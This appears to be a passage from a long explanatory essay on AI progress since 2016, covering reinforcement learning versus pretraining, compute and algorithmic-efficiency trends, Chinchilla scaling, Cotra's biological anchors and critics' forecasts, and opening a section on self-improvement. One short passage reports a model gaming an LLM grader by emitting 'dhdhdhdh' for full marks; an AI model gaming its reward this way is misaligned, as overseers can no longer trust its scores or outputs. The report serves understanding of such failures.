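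Supporters could reply that inefficiency hardly matters when experience costs almost nothing. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) cites a system that ran a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for $25. At that price, Rainbow's 18 million frames would cost 45 cents. Irpan had already accepted this argument for games, but most real tasks have no cheap and accurate simulator. A robot that learns to carry dishes by trial and error will break some of them, and nobody can rerun a company many times to find out which decisions were good.

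Later methods needed fewer frames to learn a game. EfficientZero succeeded after two hours of practice per game, which showed that the inefficiency was partly due to the early methods. The lack of transfer was a more serious problem for anyone who hoped that reward would produce general intelligence, because a system that starts again with every task gains only specialized skills, even if it learns each one efficiently.

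Irpan suggested, among other ways forward, training a network by some faster method first and using reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step". The first AlphaGo had learned this way, starting with human games.

### What became of Universe

With Universe, OpenAI hoped to get transfer by training one agent on a huge variety of tasks, but the launch announcement already contained signs of trouble. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games came with a reward, and OpenAI had to build a separate neural network to read the scores off the screen. An agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour and easily beat people. On some web tasks, though, reinforcement learning made little progress because the agent rarely earned a reward by chance. The agent could solve those tasks when it copied recordings of people doing them.

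Universe's screen was 1,024 by 768 pixels. A button 100 pixels wide and 30 high covers about 0.4% of it, so a random click hits the button about once in 260 tries. If a task takes five such clicks in the right order, random clicking succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A person can read the labels on the buttons, so they don't need to search at random.

By 2018 OpenAI had replaced Universe with *Gym Retro*, a collection of about 1,000 classic video games. It had none of Universe's web tasks. Irpan had heard that Universe was too difficult, so "not much got done".

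Karpathy worked on the web tasks. He told Patel that he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI, and had wanted an agent that could do office work on a real computer. He now thinks the project was "way too early". The agents had no useful internal picture of what was on the screen, and the rewards were too rare for them to learn one. The computer-using agents of 2025 were built for much the same work, but on top of language models that could already read. Karpathy was speaking in hindsight, long after he left OpenAI, but the 2016 announcement supports his view, since training agents to copy people had worked where training them on reward alone had not.

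### Two video games at enormous scale

OpenAI had more success with reward alone in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each side sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The program learned without any human games, mostly by playing against its current self and sometimes against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

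OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for games as long as Dota, but found that it mainly needed more computation. Its program played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, while a professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played for a little over one year. Training the program took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 used a year later.

The program then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, it won 99.0%. The main restriction was that it could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI had tried up to 25, but the program learned the extra ones too slowly to reach professional level in time.

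People still built their knowledge of the game into the training in other ways. Berner and colleagues gave the program points for events such as collecting resources, and report that these extra rewards were important. Hand-written rules determined which items the program bought, and it received tables of data rather than the picture on the screen.

Some of what OpenAI Five learned carried over to new conditions. It could play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. It also kept its skill through changes to the game's rules and to its own network. OpenAI used the same training system for a robot hand, which learned to turn a block in simulation and then turned a real one. But the hand had its own network, so it used none of what OpenAI Five had learned from Dota.

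DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to predict what human players would do. This alone made it better than 84% of them, Gizmodo reported. Reinforcement learning in a league of competing agents then put it above 99.8% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In an earlier version, announced in January 2019, each agent had played for up to 200 years, or about ten million games, according to Vinyals, who led the project.

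AlphaStar became a good StarCraft player by imitating human games, and training on reward then made it one of the best. DeepMind (2019) started the final league only with agents that had already learned from human games. StarCraft strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that plays only itself can keep cycling through the same strategies without discovering new ones. Human games gave AlphaStar a varied set of strategies to start from.

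OpenAI Five showed that reward could produce superhuman skill from scratch, given enough play and a carefully designed score. Neither program could do anything outside its own game. Irpan wrote in 2024 that self-play "sputtered and died" outside game-like worlds with a clear reward.

### Gato

In May 2022 DeepMind published *A Generalist Agent*, by Reed and colleagues, which described Gato, a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that could do 604 tasks. Gato used the same parameters to play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It achieved at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

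Gato learned by prediction. Reed and colleagues turned text, images, joystick presses and arm movements into tokens, and trained a single network to predict the next token of text or the next action. Most of the game recordings came from specialist agents that had learned their skills separately through reinforcement learning, and Gato learned those skills together by predicting the agents' actions.

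It is less clear how much Gato's skills helped one another. Its earlier training helped it learn some of four new tasks from a few demonstrations, but on one of them, the Atari game Boxing, it had no advantage over a network trained from scratch. Gato had the breadth researchers in 2016 had hoped for from a reinforcement learning agent, but it was closer to a large collection of skills than to an agent that quickly masters new ones.

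GPT-3 had by then shown much better transfer, in text alone, without any reward.

### Reward returns on top of prediction

A pretrained language model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. It may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained in two steps. It first trained the network to imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the network's answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the first network to produce answers that the second scored highly.

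Irpan pointed out that after a little training on examples of instructions and answers, a network with under 1% of GPT-3's parameters outperformed the original GPT-3. He had not expected it to be so easy to make a text predictor follow instructions. He thought LeCun's slide had come "slightly true", and reported that researchers preferred to spend extra compute on pretraining or imitation.

Training against a learned judge is also limited, because the model being trained can exploit the judge's mistakes. Karpathy described a case in which one language model marked another's maths, and the second model's score suddenly became perfect. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. Developers could train the judge to mark that string as wrong, but the model would find another string that fooled it.

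Maths and programming offer a way round this problem, because a simple program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. Training a model on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model to depend on this method. o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

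OpenAI did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek did, in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. One step of the training works as follows:

1. The network receives a problem and writes a group of separate attempts, for example 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also gave a small reward for the correct layout.)
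3. Each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Limits on the size of each change keep the network from drifting too far at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. The network becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four correct attempts.

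This is a crude way to learn. If a model takes three wrong turns before finding the answer, training makes those wrong turns more likely too. Karpathy called it "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single number at the end of a long piece of work is used to score every step. The method still works because wrong turns are more common in failed attempts, so over many problems training reinforces useful steps more than useless ones.

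DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained network, without first showing it examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same AIME exam. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being told to.

Pretraining made those gains possible. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from them. On a problem that it solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 contains at least one success in 93% of cases, and each attempt yields about 0.6 bits of information. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right about once in 1,000 tries, and each attempt would yield less than one-fiftieth as much information. A network with random parameters would do much worse, since it would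 rarely write a number at all.

DeepSeek also used prediction to transfer the new skill to another network, as DeepMind had with Gato. It trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter network to predict R1's written reasoning, and that network scored 72.6% on the exam. The same network scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly by reinforcement learning instead.

The gains from this training were uneven. OpenAI found that people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for maths, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel took the unevenness as a sign of a deeper weakness. Companies were paying to build separate practice environments for skills such as using Excel or a web browser. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, which suggested that the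 developers did not expect them to. A commenter replied that, just as pretraining had given models common sense, training in enough varied environments might produce an agent that can handle situations it has never practised.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable

If pretraining had already taught these networks how to solve the problems, reward only taught them to solve them more often. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved "at *k*" if at least one of *k* attempts is right. The table shows invented success rates for two problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

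| | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 96% | 30% | 50% |

The trained network is ten times better on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts the original network does better, because training made the network rely mostly on a few approaches and stop using the one that occasionally solved Problem B.

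Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). In maths, programming and questions about images, the reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more when each had many. Because a model with many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, the team read samples of the reasoning and found that the original models had valid solutions to most of the hard problems the team checked.

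In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so most of that improvement must have come from something already in the model. But random rewards didn't work on models from other families, so the result is more a warning about studies that rely on Qwen than a general finding about reinforcement learning.

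Other experiments found abilities that did seem new. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as maths and code. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. But the original had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the experiment did not test the effect of reward on a network trained only to predict ordinary text.

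A cleaner test used invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so no pretraining text could have explained them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model each operation separately. After reinforcement learning on pairs of operations, the model could carry out longer combinations than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct examples of the pairs did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model a new skill, though its parts came from earlier training.

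*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on artificial problems so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for it. It helped little when the model could already solve the problems reliably, or when pretraining had not included at least a few examples of that kind.

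The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also matters less for long tasks. If a job has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job about 1% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Someone who needs the whole job done would reasonably say that the second model can do it and the first can't, even if both could do every step.

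### The current case for reward

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton stated the strongest version of the reinforcement learning view in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To get enough food, it has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its stores and deal with other squirrels that might steal them. They argued that the squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because in a complex environment it needs all of them to maximise that one reward.

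This is plausible in principle, because evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for a single standard, reproductive success. But the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which was the basis of LeCun's and Irpan's earlier objections. The hypothesis is about what reward can eventually produce, so it could be true even if prediction produces general ability first.

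In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that prediction might stop being enough because a system trained only on what people have written inherits their mistakes. A model trained on the writing of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. To get beyond the beliefs of its time, they argued, a system has to try things and see what happens. They expected future agents to learn from results in the world over months or years. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on a person's sleep and heart rate.

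"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a good argument for learning from reward, but the argument doesn't require a system to start from nothing. One of the paper's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It first learned from about 100,000 human proofs, then produced 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This follows LeCun's order, with prediction before reinforcement learning, but gives reinforcement learning a far larger role than he did.

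Karpathy disagrees with Sutton more directly. He told Patel that animals get most of their abilities from evolution, and that people use something like reinforcement learning for physical skills such as throwing but hardly at all for solving problems. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so he sees pretraining on human text as the practical substitute, a "crappy evolution" that gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Patel replied on Sutton's behalf that evolution gives an animal a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy partly agreed. He thought pretraining supplied both knowledge and general problem-solving methods, and that the models might do better with less of the knowledge.

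By early 2026 Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company aiming to build AI that learns from its own experience. The press reported in February that the company was raising about $1 billion.

### What would settle it

The order of events favours prediction. Every system that had shown broad ability by the end of 2025 had first learned from large amounts of human data, and reinforcement learning had its widest effect after that. This doesn't prove that the order was necessary, because since 2020 developers have spent far more on language models than on agents that learn from scratch, so those agents have not been tested as thoroughly.

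To show that reward can provide general ability by itself, an agent would have to start with random parameters, never train on human text, demonstrations or recorded games, and still become competent in many unrelated fields. AlphaZero met the first two conditions in three board games, though it was given the rules. The agent would also have to learn unfamiliar tasks without a new training run for each, which was Universe's original goal.

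It would be hard to isolate the effect of reward in such a test. An agent that explored the web would soon read human writing, and might do well because reward had led it to learn from text. A simulated world would avoid that, but its designers might build much of the solution into the rewards, as the Dota team partly did. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, since supporters could always say that the world was too simple or the training too short.

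Experiments on pretrained models can answer a narrower version of the question sooner. Researchers could train one model by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, leave out whole fields such as law or laboratory work, and compare the result with the original model on those fields. If Patel's doubts are right, the trained model should do little better there. If it instead learned those fields much faster than the original, reward would have added general ability, even though prediction came first.

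## How far more computation explains the progress since 2016

Developers used far more computation in 2025 than in 2016, both for training on text and for reinforcement learning. If this increase explains most of the progress, the people who forecast human-level AI by extrapolating computing power had roughly the right method. But hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI might arrive if most of the progress came from new ideas.

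### The 2018 trend and what followed

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing roughly tenfold a year, and thought this might continue for several more years. Brockman told a US House committee that OpenAI expected it to continue for another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

The "AI and Compute" trend ended almost immediately. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth slowed before companies ran out of money. Carey had calculated that they could afford to keep up with the trend until a single experiment cost about $20 billion, and nobody had spent close to that.

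Growth then resumed at a slower pace. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the leading language models, or about 10,000-fold in total. The last column of the table shows where tenfold growth a year from AlphaGo Zero would have led.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | 2018 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | 2016 | 7 × 10²¹ | |
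| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³⁰ |

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and it used about 70,000 times as much compute as Google's 2016 translation system. Companies often keep these figures secret, and later models may have used more. If the 2018 trend had continued, somebody would have trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 by the spring of 2021.

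### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, so their dates depended on falling prices. They were roughly right about prices. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 20 months. Moravec had considered doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months.

But most of the growth in training came from spending. The cost of training the leading models rises about 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for only the remaining factor of 5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.4. Over five years, compute grows

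5⁵ ≈ 3,100-fold,

of which spending contributes a factor of about 525 and cheaper computation a factor of about 6. With a fixed budget and chips improving by 49% a year, a 10,000-fold increase would have taken 23 years.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil built such budgets into his main forecast.

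Spending cannot grow like this for long. The world spent about $1 trillion on all hardware in 2018, and according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that amount a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that leading training runs are also getting about 40% longer each year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

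### Dividing the credit

To compare computation with better methods, researchers measure both in the same unit. Suppose a new training method reaches the same test results as an old one with a quarter of the compute. A developer who uses the new method gets as much from 10²⁴ FLOP as the old one would from 4 × 10²⁴. The larger number is the run's "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

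Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months. At the central rate there are six halvings in four years, so a developer could match a model like GPT-3 four years later with

3 × 10²³ / 2⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Over the same four years, compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 5⁴ = 625, so effective compute grows by a factor of 625 × 64 = 40,000. Because the two factors multiply, compute's share of the growth is a ratio of logarithms, log 625 / log 40,000, or about 61%.

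Other methods give similar or higher rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated an efficiency gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found four- to eightfold for two generations of Meta's Llama models. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guessed tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

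| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over four years | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of Epoch AI's interval) | 11 | 73% |
| 2.8 (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 64 | 61% |
| 10 (Ho's guess) | 10,000 | 41% |
| 60 (MIRI's catch-up estimate) | 13 million | 28% |

The last row measures how quickly developers can repeat what a larger model has already done. They can train a small model on the larger one's answers, which saves a lot of compute but doesn't produce abilities that no model had before.

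The data behind all these estimates are poor. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this one comparison gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. More careful estimates use more models, but some still assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that this assumption could have made the estimate in one of his own papers up to nine times too high.

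### The Chinchilla correction

One of the best understood improvements corrected a mistake about scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra compute on larger networks. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and others at DeepMind, concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each about 3.2 times, instead of making the network 5.4 times as large.

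Hoffmann's team fitted the loss *L* with a formula,

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a network and too little text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.06 and the data penalty 0.25, so GPT-3 was short of data.

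The usual summary of the rule is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the best size for a compute budget *C* is

*N* = √(*C* / 120).

The 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 would have produced a better model with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.96, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same compute. Later researchers found errors in the formula's fitted constants but still recommended scaling parameters and training data together.

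Kaplan's team was wrong partly because it studied small networks and left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, gwern inferred from the new rule that parameter counts would stop rising for networks that use all their parameters on every token. Developers have since used even more data relative to parameters. A smaller model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than the rule recommends.

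### Ideas that need scale

By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, added up to less than a tenfold gain at that size.

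They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of 2016, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,400.

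On these figures, someone in 2016 who expected existing networks to improve through size alone would have needed about 350 times more compute than was available by 2023. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have taken about three and a half more years to reach that level. The real delay would have been longer, because recurrent networks use thousands of chips less efficiently than transformers do. The transformer was very important, but a developer who never scaled it up would have gained little from it.

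This also makes "algorithmic progress" hard to measure. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and invents nothing. The transformer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM's, because the gap widens with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with the previous year's transformer. So some of the progress attributed to efficiency in the table may be due to compute.

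However, the evidence comes from small experiments. The largest network had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. The factor of 352 depends on the curves staying straight far beyond the tested range.

Better data is another large part of the efficiency gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) combined published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 collection was much like GPT-2's training text, while the 2025 one came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise text that improves a model. The networks were again small and tested mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, and large networks may be less sensitive to poor text. The researchers add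 that model research also made larger runs possible by keeping training stable, which their efficiency measure doesn't count.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy was the most thorough attempt to turn these quantities into a date. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her method for working out when somebody could afford to train it had four steps:

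1. Estimate the compute that training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several biological "anchors", including a network about as powerful as the brain, the computation in one human lifetime, and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution.
2. Reduce that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how much compute the largest spender could buy, from chip prices and budgets.
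4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement, and average over the anchors.

In Cotra's estimate, the computation needed to train a brain-sized network depended on how long a task takes before anyone can tell whether it went well. If feedback comes after an hour instead of a second, each training example requires 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra considered tasks lasting from seconds to years.

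Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) concludes that most of her model's structure held up but one input made the date wrong. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200%, or a factor of 3. She was close on chip prices and on how much companies would spend. She also ignored the growing length of training runs, but that error was smaller.

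A simplified calculation shows how much the rate of efficiency gain matters. Suppose the requirement was 10¹² times the compute of the largest run in 2020, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI. If efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 18 years. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year and reaches it in less than 12 years.

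Cotra had based the 30% mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than this because researchers can make progress on a well-defined test more easily than on general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticised her choice of value for it at the time. Marius Hobbhahn objected that she had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

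Nobody has built the AI in question, so Alexander's judgment that 2050 is too late can't yet be checked against the actual date. He bases it on newer forecasts, which rely on the same kind of reasoning. The threefold efficiency gain is also less certain than his account suggests. If much of it came from applying a few inventions at increasing scale, it will shrink when compute growth slows, and a model that treats efficiency and compute growth as separate will give dates that are too early.

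In 2018 Carey calculated that simulating a brain for the first eighteen years of life would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the middle estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is slightly more than Grok 4 used. He argued that an AI with this much compute could learn what an eighteen-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person and had similar data and built-in knowledge. Language models trained on this scale know far more facts than any teenager but are much worse at learning an unfamiliar job. Carey calculated that training runs would reach this size by about the start of 2022 if the 2018 trend continued. The largest known run came close only in 2025, and at least one of his other conditions was still unmet.

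### The doubters' record

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known case that human-level AI required a different kind of method. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, could not tell causes from correlations and could not be relied on. He wanted to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as algebra does, because a rule like *x* + 0 = *x* holds for every number, including ones that never appeared in training.

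Much of Marcus's description of the systems of 2018 was accurate, but his implied forecast that networks would need a symbolic component to get much further was less so. Two years later, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, mostly because it was larger, and it had no symbolic component. His complaint about reliability still applies, since language models state falsehoods confidently. He could also cite the fact that current models often write and run computer programs to get exact answers, which is a form of symbol manipulation. But networks learned to write those programs by predicting text, which is not how he expected the two to be combined.

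LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what happens to the object. LeCun may still be right about physical skills such as clearing a table, which is much harder than answering a question about one.

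LeCun has not changed his general view. Transformer reports that before he left Meta in 2025, he said scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. His alternative, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next and ignores details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before. This is promising, but language models have a far wider range of abilities. The strongest evidence for LeCun's view is still that machines need much more experience than people do. A learner in Florida must practise driving for 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation.

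Yudkowsky has conceded more than either of them. He told Fridman in 2023 that he did not think stacking more transformer layers would lead all the way to AGI, but that GPT-4 was already "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had underestimated what size alone could do, but readers have since argued about how much he was retracting. Some remember him dismissing neural networks altogether, while gwern recalls that he thought they might work one day and would be dangerous if they did.

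Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's method, partly because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant. According to Alexander, no such change had happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates has held up. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever did as much as anyone to establish scaling, so his change of emphasis attracted attention. In an interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He still expected compute to matter, and Transformer quotes him as saying it would be research "just with big computers".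 He also has a commercial interest in being right, because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue research outside the large laboratories.

Several developments support him. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and concentrated on the training that follows pretraining. It also summarises a finding that reasoning models, which began with o1, brought as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Using compute in a new way seems to have mattered more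 in this period than using more of it.

But developers combined two existing methods, reinforcement learning and language models, and then scaled up the combination, so this was hardly a return to the research of 2012. Developers still use the transformer, and training compute for leading models was still growing about fivefold a year in late 2026. The index has also kept rising in a nearly straight line, with no sign yet of the slowdown one would expect if a necessary idea were missing.

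In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its index, real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. This shows a gap between test scores and useful work, but it doesn't show whether more compute would close it.

### What would show that an idea was missing

A single failure is weak evidence that more computation won't help, because abilities can appear only in larger models, as arithmetic did with GPT-3. Someone who had tested only a smaller version might have concluded that neural networks needed a separate module for adding numbers.

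A more convincing result would be an ability that stayed flat while everything else improved. For example, researchers could measure how well models learn a job from a week of experience, using jobs that no developer had trained them for. If effective compute grew a thousandfold and the loss kept falling as the scaling laws predict, but performance on these jobs barely improved, adding more compute would seem unlikely to help. Even then, the cause might be a lack of suitable data.

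If a rival method succeeded, comparing it with the old one would give decisive evidence of whether an idea had been missing. Researchers would train both at several sizes on the same data and compare the curves, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and transformers. If the new method was ten times more efficient at every size, the idea saved money, but the old method would eventually have reached the same performance with more compute. If the old method levelled off below human performance and the new one did not, an idea had been missing.

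The transformer falls between these cases. The LSTM's curve was less steep than the transformer's, but it had not levelled off in the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. They also warn that such an advantage can be hard to see in small networks, so a laboratory might already have tried the missing idea on a small model, found little benefit and dropped it.

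## Whether self-improvement begins the path to human-level AI or comes late on it

Human researchers came up with the transformer and the other main ideas behind recent progress. Supporters of seed AI had expected a program to take over AI research early, while it was still below human level at most things, and then improve itself to human level. Others expected AI to become useful for research gradually, at about the same rate as it became useful for everything else. On that view, self-improvement comes late and has no definite starting point.

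### One project or many

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI's abilities to increase rapidly, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, includes his definition, under which the increase would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would end up far smarter than anything else and could quickly develop technology that would take people decades.

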